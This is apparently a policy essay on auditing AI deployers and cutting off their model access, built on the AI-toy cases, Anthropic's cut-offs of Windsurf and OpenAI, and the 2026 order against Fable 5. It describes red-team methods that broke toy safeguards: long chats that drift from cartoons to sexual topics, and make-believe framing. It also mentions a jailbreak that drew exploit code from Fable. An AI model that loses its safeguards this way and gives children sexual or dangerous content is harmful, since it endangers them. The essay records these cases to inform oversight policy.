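Google checks some outside apps once and others repeatedly, depending on the data they request. According to Nango, an app that only sends email through Gmail needs a one-off review, while an app that reads email also needs a yearly security assessment.

Yearly renewal is workable for small software companies if the tests are standard enough. Google's *Security Assessment* explains that the standardised requirements allow more automated testing. Prices seem to have fallen a lot. Early assessments cost between $15,000 and $75,000, according to Plushcap's *Google OAuth Reverification*, a summary of a software company's blog post. Renewals could be cheaper if the app hadn't changed much. In May 2026, a developer expected to pay at least $675 per app (Temple, 2026, *CASA Assessment*). Part of the fall could reflect less thorough checks.

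A yearly bill can also lead developers to request less access. Another developer replied to Temple that apps can often be made to work with less sensitive permissions, which would avoid the assessment. AI deployers could respond the same way. If relaxed cyber safeguards came with a yearly audit, a security firm that mostly patches known flaws might decide that the standard safeguards were enough, which would reduce the risk before any audit took place.

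The tests themselves apply less well to AI deployers, because they cover only how an app handles data. A deployer could pass them all and still sell a tutor that coaxes nine-year-olds into talking about trouble at home. Automated tests of conversations can catch some of this behavior, but they have to be run many times, and someone has to judge the doubtful answers.

Google's system is better evidence that repeat checks are affordable than that they improve compliance.

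### Frequency, surprise and who pays the auditor

The auditor's independence seems to matter most. Under the old system, auditors visited plants in Gujarat three times a year, but their reports were often false. Changing how auditors got their work and pay, and checking what they reported, made the reports far more accurate without adding any ordinary audit visits. Doubling the regulator's inspections in the same state at around the same time achieved little. The two experiments changed different kinds of visit, so the comparison isn't perfect, and either result might have been different in another industry.

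Audits can be independent without public funding if deployers pay a fixed fee into a fund and can't choose the auditor or withhold the money after a bad report. Suppose 300 makers of children's products each pay $20,000 for an audit, and back-checks of 60 of them cost $5,000 each. The back-checks would add $300,000 to a $6 million bill, or $1,000 per company.

An auditor with 15 of these products would face about three back-checks. If back-checks never missed a fault, they would expose at least one false pass about 64% of the time for an auditor who wrongly passed 29% of products, but only about 6% of the time for one who wrongly passed 2%. Back-checks are therefore likely to catch auditors who cheat habitually, but they will usually miss an auditor who takes a single bribe.

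Surprise probably comes second in importance. The fish-vendor experiment found much more hiding when inspections were frequent and predictable, and the PIP case shows what a company may hide. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) points out that earlier work on AI auditing mostly assumed the audited company would be honest. But not every visit has to be a surprise, since the Gujarat auditors made appointments with the plants and only the back-checks were unannounced.

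Inspection frequency matters more for AI than for factories because AI products change quickly and reports soon go out of date. But the interval formula assumes that auditors report what they find. If they don't, a shorter interval mainly produces more false reports. A company that audits itself, as FoloToy did for a week, is the least independent auditor. I would reform how auditors are hired and paid before paying for more visits.

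## What happens when a deployer is cut off

OpenAI cut off the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025, and the company's talking bear was back on sale within two weeks. When researchers retested the bear a year later, it had improved. A talking bunny made by another company, Alilo, failed the tests in both years. Its box advertised an OpenAI model that OpenAI says it never sold to Alilo directly.

### FoloToy's two weeks off sale

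On November 13, 2025, PIRG published its tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In the tests, FoloToy's $99 bear, Kumma, told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up teacher-student role-play unprompted. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models on a web page.

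OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week for breaking OpenAI's rules on protecting minors (Veltman, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). On November 19, FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn its AI products from its website and was auditing itself (Bacon, *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, 2025).

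Reports differ on when FoloToy resumed sales of its teddy bear. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* dates the announcement to a Monday, apparently November 24, while Bacon dates it to a Friday, apparently November 28. Monday fits better, because AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear was on sale on Thursday, November 27, at the old price. FoloToy said it had spent a "full week" on review and testing.

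It is less clear which model the bear used after that. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's web page and inferred that OpenAI had restored access, but OpenAI didn't reply when asked. According to *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that quotes an NBC News article, Wang told NBC News in December that FoloToy ran partly on GPT-5, while OpenAI told NBC News that FoloToy was still banned.

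OpenAI knows more about its own bans than anyone can learn from a menu, so it probably hadn't restored access. Wang could still have been right if FoloToy was getting GPT-5 through a reseller, a cloud platform or another firm's account. In that case, the ban would have changed little except which company billed FoloToy.

### The model named on Alilo's box

PIRG tested the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up, in December 2025. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the bunny started discussing sexual topics after about 20 minutes, compared with ten for Kumma. One conversation that started with *Peppa Pig* ended with a list of fetishes.

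The toy company Alilo claimed to use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from the company's domain, and was investigating, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a result. WSB-TV's *Would you like to learn how matches work?* found that the toy's box still advertised GPT-4o mini in April 2026.

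There is no evidence that Alilo was ever OpenAI's customer or that OpenAI ever sanctioned it. The box may be wrong, but the missing domain is weak evidence of that, since the bunny could have reached OpenAI through a reseller. Either way, OpenAI had no account in Alilo's name to close.

### Did the suspension make Kumma safer?

Of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, only Alilo's bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). ConsumerAffairs lists Kumma among the toys that had improved. But the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* that all seven toys, including Kumma, told researchers where to find dangerous household items.

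FoloToy improved after OpenAI suspended it, while Alilo, which OpenAI didn't punish, failed again, but the suspension may not be the reason for the difference. FoloToy also had terrible publicity, switched to newer models, and said it had strengthened its own filters. Any of these could explain its improvement. Miko 3, a robot that PIRG had criticised for discouraging children from leaving, improved as well, and nobody reported that a model company had suspended its maker. Publicity isn't always enough, though, since Alilo's was about as bad as FoloToy's.

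Two toys are too few to show whether suspension leads to improvement. If every criticised toy had a 50% chance of improving within a year, whether or not it was suspended, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the suspended toy improved and the other didn't. PIRG could learn more by running the same long conversations on each model that Kumma's owners can choose. The improvement probably came from FoloToy's own filters if the safeguards hold on every model, and from the newest model if they hold only on that one.

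### How long conversations got past short tests

An inspector who spent five minutes with Kumma, a toy bear, in 2025 would have found fairly few problems. Early in a conversation, all three toys that PIRG fully tested tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence. When asked about cocaine, Kumma called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. The worst answers came in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, when the researchers moved gradually from a children's cartoon to dating and then to "kink". After that, Kumma brought up sexual topics that they hadn't mentioned.

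OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" (quoted by Murray and colleagues). R.J. Cross, a co-author of both PIRG reports, told KERO that the two worst toys of 2026 at first responded as if to a child but later lost that context.

In 2025, Miko 3 carried almost nothing over from one question to the next. An hour with it was like sixty separate one-minute conversations, so a short test was much more informative than it would be for a product that remembers more. An auditor should therefore find out how much of a conversation a product retains before deciding how long to test it.

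How a question is asked matters as well as length. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested five toys sold on Amazon, and all five failed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*. Most declined to answer direct questions about sex or violence, but a game of make-believe got some to talk about sex in detail. The toys' conversation transcripts often left out words or whole sentences, so an auditor should record the toy rather than rely on the maker's transcripts. Repeating questions matters too, because Alilo's bunny refused to tell a WSB-TV producer where to find matches but later answered a reporter who asked much the same thing.

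A week could have been long enough for FoloToy to test Kumma properly. Twenty conversations of an hour each take about half a working week. If a toy goes wrong in 15% of long conversations, 20 of them have about a 96% chance of exposing the fault at least once. A hundred five-minute chats might not expose it.

### When the threat of revocation works

Cutting off one deployer might also persuade others to behave. Suppose a company saves *s* dollars by skipping safeguards, has a probability *p* of being caught and cut off, and would lose *L* dollars if that happened. If it cares only about money, it will pay for the safeguards when:

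*s* < *pL*

If skipping them saves $50,000 and the probability is 10%, the loss has to exceed $500,000.

The probability of being cut off can be low because someone has to notice the fault and the model company then has to act. PIRG's explicit conversations with Kumma on GPT-4o presumably passed through OpenAI's API, yet OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG published them. Outside testers can't cover many products. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, when a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, which suggests that a toy sold there had up to a one in seven chance of being tested. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China at over 1,500. If PIRG picked seven of those at random, each would have about a 0.5% chance of being tested, and the loss would have to exceed roughly $10 million to deter it. The real chance is higher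 for well-known toys, which journalists and other groups also test.

The loss has a ceiling as well. A company that loses access can close or switch to another model, and it will choose whichever costs less. If closing would cost it *V* and switching would cost *K*, including sales lost in the meantime, then:

*L* = min(*V*, *K*)

Suppose a toymaker earns $10,000 a week and would need two weeks and $15,000 of engineering to switch to another model. Losing access would cost it $35,000. If it saved $50,000 by breaking the rules, the threat of losing access wouldn't deter it, even if the model company caught every violation.

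FoloToy probably lost far less than $500,000 from the interruption, though the bad publicity may have cost it more later. The company's costs aren't public, but Kumma's price gives some idea. If FoloToy made $40 on each bear, it would have had to miss 12,500 sales in those two weeks to lose that much. Huawei, a much larger company, sold 10,000 of its talking plush toys in China in their first week, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by SoylentNews (2026).

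If every model company refused to serve the invented toymaker for a year, it would lose $520,000, which would only just deter it at a 10% chance of being caught. The other option is to raise that chance, which re-audits could do. At 50%, any loss above $100,000 would deter the toymaker, but switching to another model company would cost it far less than that.

Suppose a security firm makes $2 million of profit a year from access to a model with relaxed cyber safeguards, and no other supplier offers anything comparable. A 10% chance of losing that access for a year costs the firm $200,000 on average, far more than a $50,000 saving. The threat of revocation is therefore much more effective against deployers that need something scarce than against a toymaker or a recipe app, which could use almost any model.

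Mistakes weaken the threat. If a company that keeps its safeguards still has a probability *f* of losing access wrongly, it expects to pay *s* + *fL* when it behaves and *pL* when it doesn't. It then has a reason to behave only if:

*s* < (*p* − *f*)*L*

A 2% chance of a wrongful cut-off raises the required loss in the first example from $500,000 to $625,000. A model company that bans more accounts but makes many more mistakes could deter less.

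None of this describes the product manager who added three lines to the tutor's prompt without thinking about safety, or a fraudster who expects to get caught eventually and plans to sign up again under another name. Revocation can still stop what the fraudster is doing now, but how long that lasts depends on the entry check, which was weak at most model companies in PIRG's sign-up test.

### Moving to another model

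A deployer that switches models may end up with a safer product or a worse one. When PIRG ran Kumma on the French model Mistral Large, the bear described in especially close detail how to light a match. On GPT-4o it gave the sexual explanations. Kumma already offered owners a choice of models before the suspension, so switching may have required almost no new engineering.

Revoking a deployer's access reduces harm only if its product closes or does less damage after switching to another model. Switching can also leave the product with less oversight, especially if the deployer moves to an open-weight model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous AI models after release, excludes open models because most of the restrictions it discusses can't be enforced on them.

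A deployer that loses access may switch to another model, where the original provider can't monitor its traffic. This risk is a good reason to try fixing the problems first when a deployer is careless but willing to cooperate, though not to keep supplying a security firm that attacks networks without permission. The firm may find a substitute, but finding one takes time, and the substitute may be less capable. If the provider left access on to monitor the traffic, it would be watching attacks that its own model was helping to carry out.

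### When shops remove a toy

Shops can stop selling a toy whichever model it uses. After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, KERO reported. All three said they would not sell Alilo's bunny, according to WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026). OpenAI's ban on FoloToy could not have stopped these retailers from selling Alilo's bunny.

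Within five days of the first findings becoming public, Amazon removed all five toys that Common Sense Media had tested. In early December it began removing most AI chatbot toys from its store, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI toys infiltrate holiday gifts, leading parents to ponder the future* (2026). Its new approval rule covers even toys whose AI features parents can switch off. It also covers products labelled for ages 14 and up if their makers market them to younger children, so makers can't avoid the rule just by changing the age label.

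*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the removed brands included Miko, whose robot PIRG had just found to be improved. In the formula, *p* and *f* were both close to 1, so better safeguards brought a toymaker no benefit. Amazon's approval process could restore the incentive to improve them by readmitting only toys with good safeguards. But TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* notes that Amazon hasn't explained in detail how it will test the toys.

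Toymakers can change shops as well as models. Best Buy was still selling the Miko Mini after Amazon's removals, and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Giella that eBay hadn't done the same as Amazon. In 2025 FoloToy sold Kumma from its own website. But losing a big shop can cost more than losing a model. If Amazon accounts for 60% of the invented toymaker's profit, a year off the site costs it $312,000, about nine times the cost of switching models. New York's ban, which the governor signed on November 24, will add fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day, and a toymaker can't avoid those by changing suppliers.

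But a shop can do little about a toy it has already sold. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to notify families who had bought one and offer refunds. A model company can cut off every toy on a deployer's account at once, including those already sold. For toys, removal from sale and loss of model access work best together. A security firm that sells directly to its clients has no shop that could remove its product.

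### People who rely on the product

Revocation also hurts users who did nothing wrong. A hospital's security firm might lose the model during a break-in, or pupils might lose their tutor the week before an exam. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications built on it and, in some industries, cause deaths or serious economic harm. They were writing mainly about withdrawing a model from everyone, but the users of a single banned deployer can face the same disruption.

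The problem grows as more people depend on a product. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days, before many applications had come to rely on either. Closing a tutoring app is a nuisance if it has 50 pupils but a crisis for some schools if it has 50,000, and the model company may hesitate to act in the larger case even if the fault is the same. This is one of the better arguments for checking a deployer early.

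O'Brien and colleagues want model companies to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable system or human operators. A model company could require deployers to have a fallback before launch. Miko 3 already has something like this, since parents can turn off its chatbot and keep the preloaded games and stories. A child would probably be less disappointed by a bear that can still play songs than by one that has gone silent. The security firm could agree beforehand to hand its unfinished jobs to another approved firm.

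Model companies could also keep a few essential customers connected. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company limits requests from everyone except approved users, such as emergency services. In another, it withdraws a model completely because attackers might break into the approved accounts. An exception for a hospital is therefore reasonable if the deployer was careless with its filters, but not if someone has stolen its API key.

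How much notice a deployer should get depends on whether another day of access would do more harm than a day without the product. If an AI teddy bear is explaining bondage to four-year-olds, the model company should cut off access immediately. If an AI maths tutor is merely too friendly, lessons can continue while the company corrects the prompt.

### Measures short of revocation

Model companies can do a lot without ending access. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into restrictions on users, limits on how often they use a model, limits on its abilities, limits on what they use it for, and shutdown. They designed these for dangerous models, but a model company could apply most of them to one deployer:

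| Measure | Talking toy | Security firm | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one user | Little help if the toy itself is faulty | Stops one rogue tester | Almost none |
| Limit the number of requests | Shortens play | Slows large-scale attacks | Slower service |
| Reset conversations or shorten the model's memory | May stop a chat before safeguards weaken | Interrupts long tests for little benefit | Stories and projects lose their thread |
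| Filter answers | Blocks much of the sexual content | May block legitimate work | Some harmless answers disappear |
| Forbid one use | Ends the children's product but not the company's other products | Allows defensive work only | Only users of the forbidden product lose it |
| End all access | Silences the toy until its maker switches models | Stops all work that depends on the model | Everyone loses the service |

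Resetting conversations looks especially promising for toys because it would give many of them the short memory that kept Miko 3's safeguards working in long chats. PIRG noted that resets might make a toy less engaging. They would also have to clear any stored memory, because turning the GoLabs Panda off and on didn't restore its safeguards. A model company could partly enforce resets by refusing requests from the toymaker that contain more than a few minutes of earlier conversation.

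Smaller penalties may also deter some deployers better, because a model company is more willing to use them. Suppose a security firm would lose $2 million if its access were revoked for a year and $500,000 if it were suspended for three months, and auditors catch half of all serious violations. If the model company revokes access for a year in 5% of the cases caught, the firm loses an average of $50,000 per violation (0.5 × 0.05 × $2 million). If it instead suspends access for three months in 80% of them, the firm loses an average of $200,000 (0.5 × 0.8 × $500,000).

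This doesn't work as well on the toymaker, which can escape a three-month suspension by switching models for $35,000. It will probably agree to repairs that cost less than switching and leave if they cost more, so the model company should make the repairs cheap. OpenAI says it gives companies tools to detect harmful content, but FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, Landymore reported. OpenAI could have made the filters a condition of access at little cost to either company.

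The model company should also decide how a suspended deployer can regain access. O'Brien and colleagues list a ban on redeploying a withdrawn model until independent reviewers approve it, and they recommend agreeing on such measures with customers in advance. If OpenAI had applied that rule to FoloToy, someone outside FoloToy would have had to test its toy bear, Kumma, before the company regained access. Testing the bear through twenty hours of conversation would have cost $3,000 at $150 an hour.

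## Who should be able to cut off access, and under what rules

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking a published rule on protecting minors. Since 2025, a model company has also cut off a customer because the two compete, and a government has cut off thousands of deployers that had broken no rule.

### Customers that were also rivals

Windsurf makes a coding tool that runs on several companies' models and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf couldn't get enough capacity from other suppliers. It stopped offering the Claude models to free and trial users unless they brought their own API keys, and temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5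 Pro by a quarter.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, adding that Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's actions would harm other companies too.

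The American Bazaar reports that three other coding tools seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf didn't. A company that is short of capacity has to turn someone away, but Anthropic probably chose Windsurf because OpenAI was rumoured to be buying it. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase. OpenAI never completed it, and Cognition bought Windsurf that July instead.

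Later that summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, and Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken those terms by using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models is standard practice and helps improve safety. It also complained that its own API remained available to Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes Wired.

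The Decoder reports that some of OpenAI's tests covered self-harm and child abuse material, so a complete ban could have hindered safety work. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It handled this case better than Windsurf's, because it pointed to a written rule and kept the most useful part of the access open. But the rule is very broad. If Anthropic launched a maths tutor, every tutoring company on its API would arguably be building a competing product.

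Anthropic openly gave commercial reasons both times, so neither case shows a company inventing a safety problem to get rid of a rival. Repeat audits would make that easier, because almost any product fails if tested for long enough. A toy that gives an unsuitable answer in 5% of conversations has a fair chance of passing a test of 20 conversations but almost no chance of passing a test of 100. A model company could therefore fail a competitor without falsifying anything, just by running a longer test than usual. Fixing the test length in advance would prevent this, as would letting someone else choose the auditor.

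### Bans on safety researchers

Testing a chatbot for dangerous answers requires asking it dangerous questions, so a classifier that relies only on the traffic may be unable to distinguish a tester from a customer who wants the answers.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six model developers and interviewed outside researchers. They found that developers enforcing their rules could suspend or close the accounts of people doing evaluations, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. They also warned that legal risk may deter research and that developers who choose which researchers get special access can favour work that is "less commercially threatening". They recommended fast-track appeals for researchers, a *safe harbour* (a promise not to punish testing done in good faith), and an access program run by an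 independent mediator.

Researchers have more options now than in 2024. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list a bug bounty, a way to report vulnerabilities, and exceptions to the usage policy. In mid-2026 the company began taking reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

These routes suit people who test Anthropic's own models. They are less useful for testing a toymaker's bear, because the tester's questions arrive under the toymaker's account. When PIRG steered conversations with Kumma towards sex, OpenAI presumably saw them as FoloToy's traffic. A determined tester could therefore get a deployer suspended by accident. PIRG also built its imitation teddy bear on Google's platform, which forbids products for children, to show that nothing would stop it. Google could arguably have banned PIRG for that.

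An auditor who registers with the model company beforehand avoids being banned, but the audit is less of a surprise because the company then knows which products are being tested. An independent body could hold the list of test accounts instead, and the model company would ask it about an account only when about to act against that account.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive security work.

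At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. A person close to Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models kept working.

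The order targeted a model and contained no accusation against any deployer, so a careful security firm and a careless toymaker would have lost access to Fable at the same time. The order is therefore poor evidence of how a regulator would treat an unsafe toy, but it does show what a government can do to deployers when no law sets out a procedure.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional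 committee that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given no details of its concern in the letter and had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique in question had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

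The available evidence supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models don't pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier.

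It is less clear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. Sacks says it did. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

Some people suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The order didn't cover OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the order to the earlier dispute. The administration said the order and the dispute were unrelated. This evidence doesn't prove retaliation, but the government gave so few reasons that outsiders couldn't rule it out, which is a problem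 even for officials who acted in good faith.

Amazon's role was also awkward. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and sells access to its models alongside those of its competitors. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, as a responsible researcher would. Amazon's chief executive then discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call.

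### Customers the government approved

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the approval letter, which listed them in an annex and called them "trusted partners". Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

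On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with it. O'Brien writes that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government approved them one by one. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release.

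This was much closer to vetting deployers than the original order was. A security firm on OpenAI's list had a 13-day head start over one that was not, though the excluded firm might have been just as trustworthy. O'Brien quotes Representative Lori Trahan as complaining, "No law. No process. No oversight." *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. It contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under a published law, with the US executive order of June 2, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews.

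The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to provide staff to help test them. If the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, customers waited 18 days for a very small gain in safety.

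The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* notes that the executive order describes the previews as voluntary and says that nothing in it creates a mandatory licensing regime. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in the previews. A model company might reasonably conclude that it is under pressure to participate.

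### A deployer goes to court

Legion LegalTech builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government over an order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

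Legion had a serious case. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, and Kessler said they don't need sign-off from other departments. But it is doubtful that letting someone use Fable counts as an export.

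US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but applied to foreigners from every country.

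The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of the first model's answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software from the "release" provision, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible because some of Fable's answers might count as controlled technology.

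The suspension disrupted Legion's work but ended before a court could settle the question. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own law firm. Rozenshtein and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both want Congress to write a proper framework.

### Notice, reasons and time to repair

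The best-known cut-offs had some of the weakest procedures. The last two rows of the table are routine procedures, for comparison.

| Cut-off | Notice | Reasons given | Chance to repair | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | Less than a week | Reported sale to OpenAI; limited capacity | No fault to repair | None reported |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None reported | Breach of the rule on competing products | None reported; safety evaluations could continue | None reported |
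| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | 90 minutes, by one account | National security, without details | Disputed | Talks with officials; a customer's lawsuit |
| Repeated high-risk requests to OpenAI | Warning email | High-risk use | Usually seven days | To OpenAI |
| EU certificate for a high-risk product | Deadline set by the assessor | Required by law | Until the deadline | Required by law |

A tutoring company whose pupils keep asking about nerve agents usually gets at least as much warning from OpenAI as Windsurf got from Anthropic.

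Commercial cut-offs are the easiest to improve because they are rarely urgent. Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice when it retires a model for everyone. It could promise the same notice to any deployer it cuts off for business reasons, except a rival that is copying its model. Sixty days would have given Windsurf time to buy capacity elsewhere, and its planned sale to OpenAI fell through within that period.

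A deployer can't fix a safety fault without knowing what it is. A model company can have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the exact wording that triggers a classifier. The model company could still tell the tutoring company that its tutor has been asking nine-year-olds about trouble at home, and provide an example. If it has no example because of zero data retention, it should at least name the category of harm.

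Some cases are too urgent for these steps. If a security firm's stolen key is being used to attack a hospital, the model company should block the key first and explain why within a day or so. The block should lapse unless someone confirms that it is still needed. If the government really thought that Fable was helping people to build cyberweapons, 90 minutes was a sensible deadline, but that doesn't justify leaving Anthropic without written details.

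### How fast an appeal has to be

Anthropic's Safeguards team investigates appeals against the company's own bans. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users fill in a form, and members of a paused organisation can click a button to request a review. On that page, Anthropic sets no deadline and warns that replies are currently slower than normal. OpenAI tells customers to appeal through a link in the warning email, or through support chat if they lost access without getting an email.

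Internal appeals correct some mistakes. Anthropic reversed bans in about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals (3%) in the first half of 2025, and in a larger share a year later. A reviewer inside the company can easily recognise that a classifier misread a novelist's request, but is badly placed to decide that their employer dropped a customer for competing with it.

An appeal also has to be quick to be worth making. The toymaker loses $10,000 for each week without a model and could switch to another for $35,000. If it is certain to win, waiting costs less than switching for up to 3.5 weeks. If it has a 50% chance, it should wait at most 1.75 weeks, because it may still have to switch afterwards (1.75 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $35,000 = $35,000). Even a perfectly fair appeal would be useless to this company if it took two months. A security firm with no substitute would have to wait however long the decision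 took.

### Do EU platform rules cover model APIs?

The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms already gives their business users this kind of protection. A marketplace that suspends a seller must give reasons, and it must generally give 30 days' notice before closing the account. Larger platforms must also have an internal complaints system and name outside mediators. A platform can close an account sooner if the law requires it or the seller has repeatedly broken its rules.

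These rules probably don't cover a model API, because the regulation applies to services that help businesses reach consumers and make sales, such as marketplaces and app stores. OpenAI's API supplies part of the maths tutor but doesn't connect the tutoring company with parents. A store for chatbots, like OpenAI's GPT Store, is more likely to be covered if its builders sell to consumers through it. In any case, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

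The EU's Digital Services Act also gives some users a right to an explanation and a way to complain, but at Anthropic it covers only part of the consumer app. A deployer that loses API access therefore depends mostly on its contract. Contracts often leave the decision to the supplier's "sole discretion", and OpenAI's terms for its security program are close to that, since they allow OpenAI to take any action it considers necessary to protect its business.

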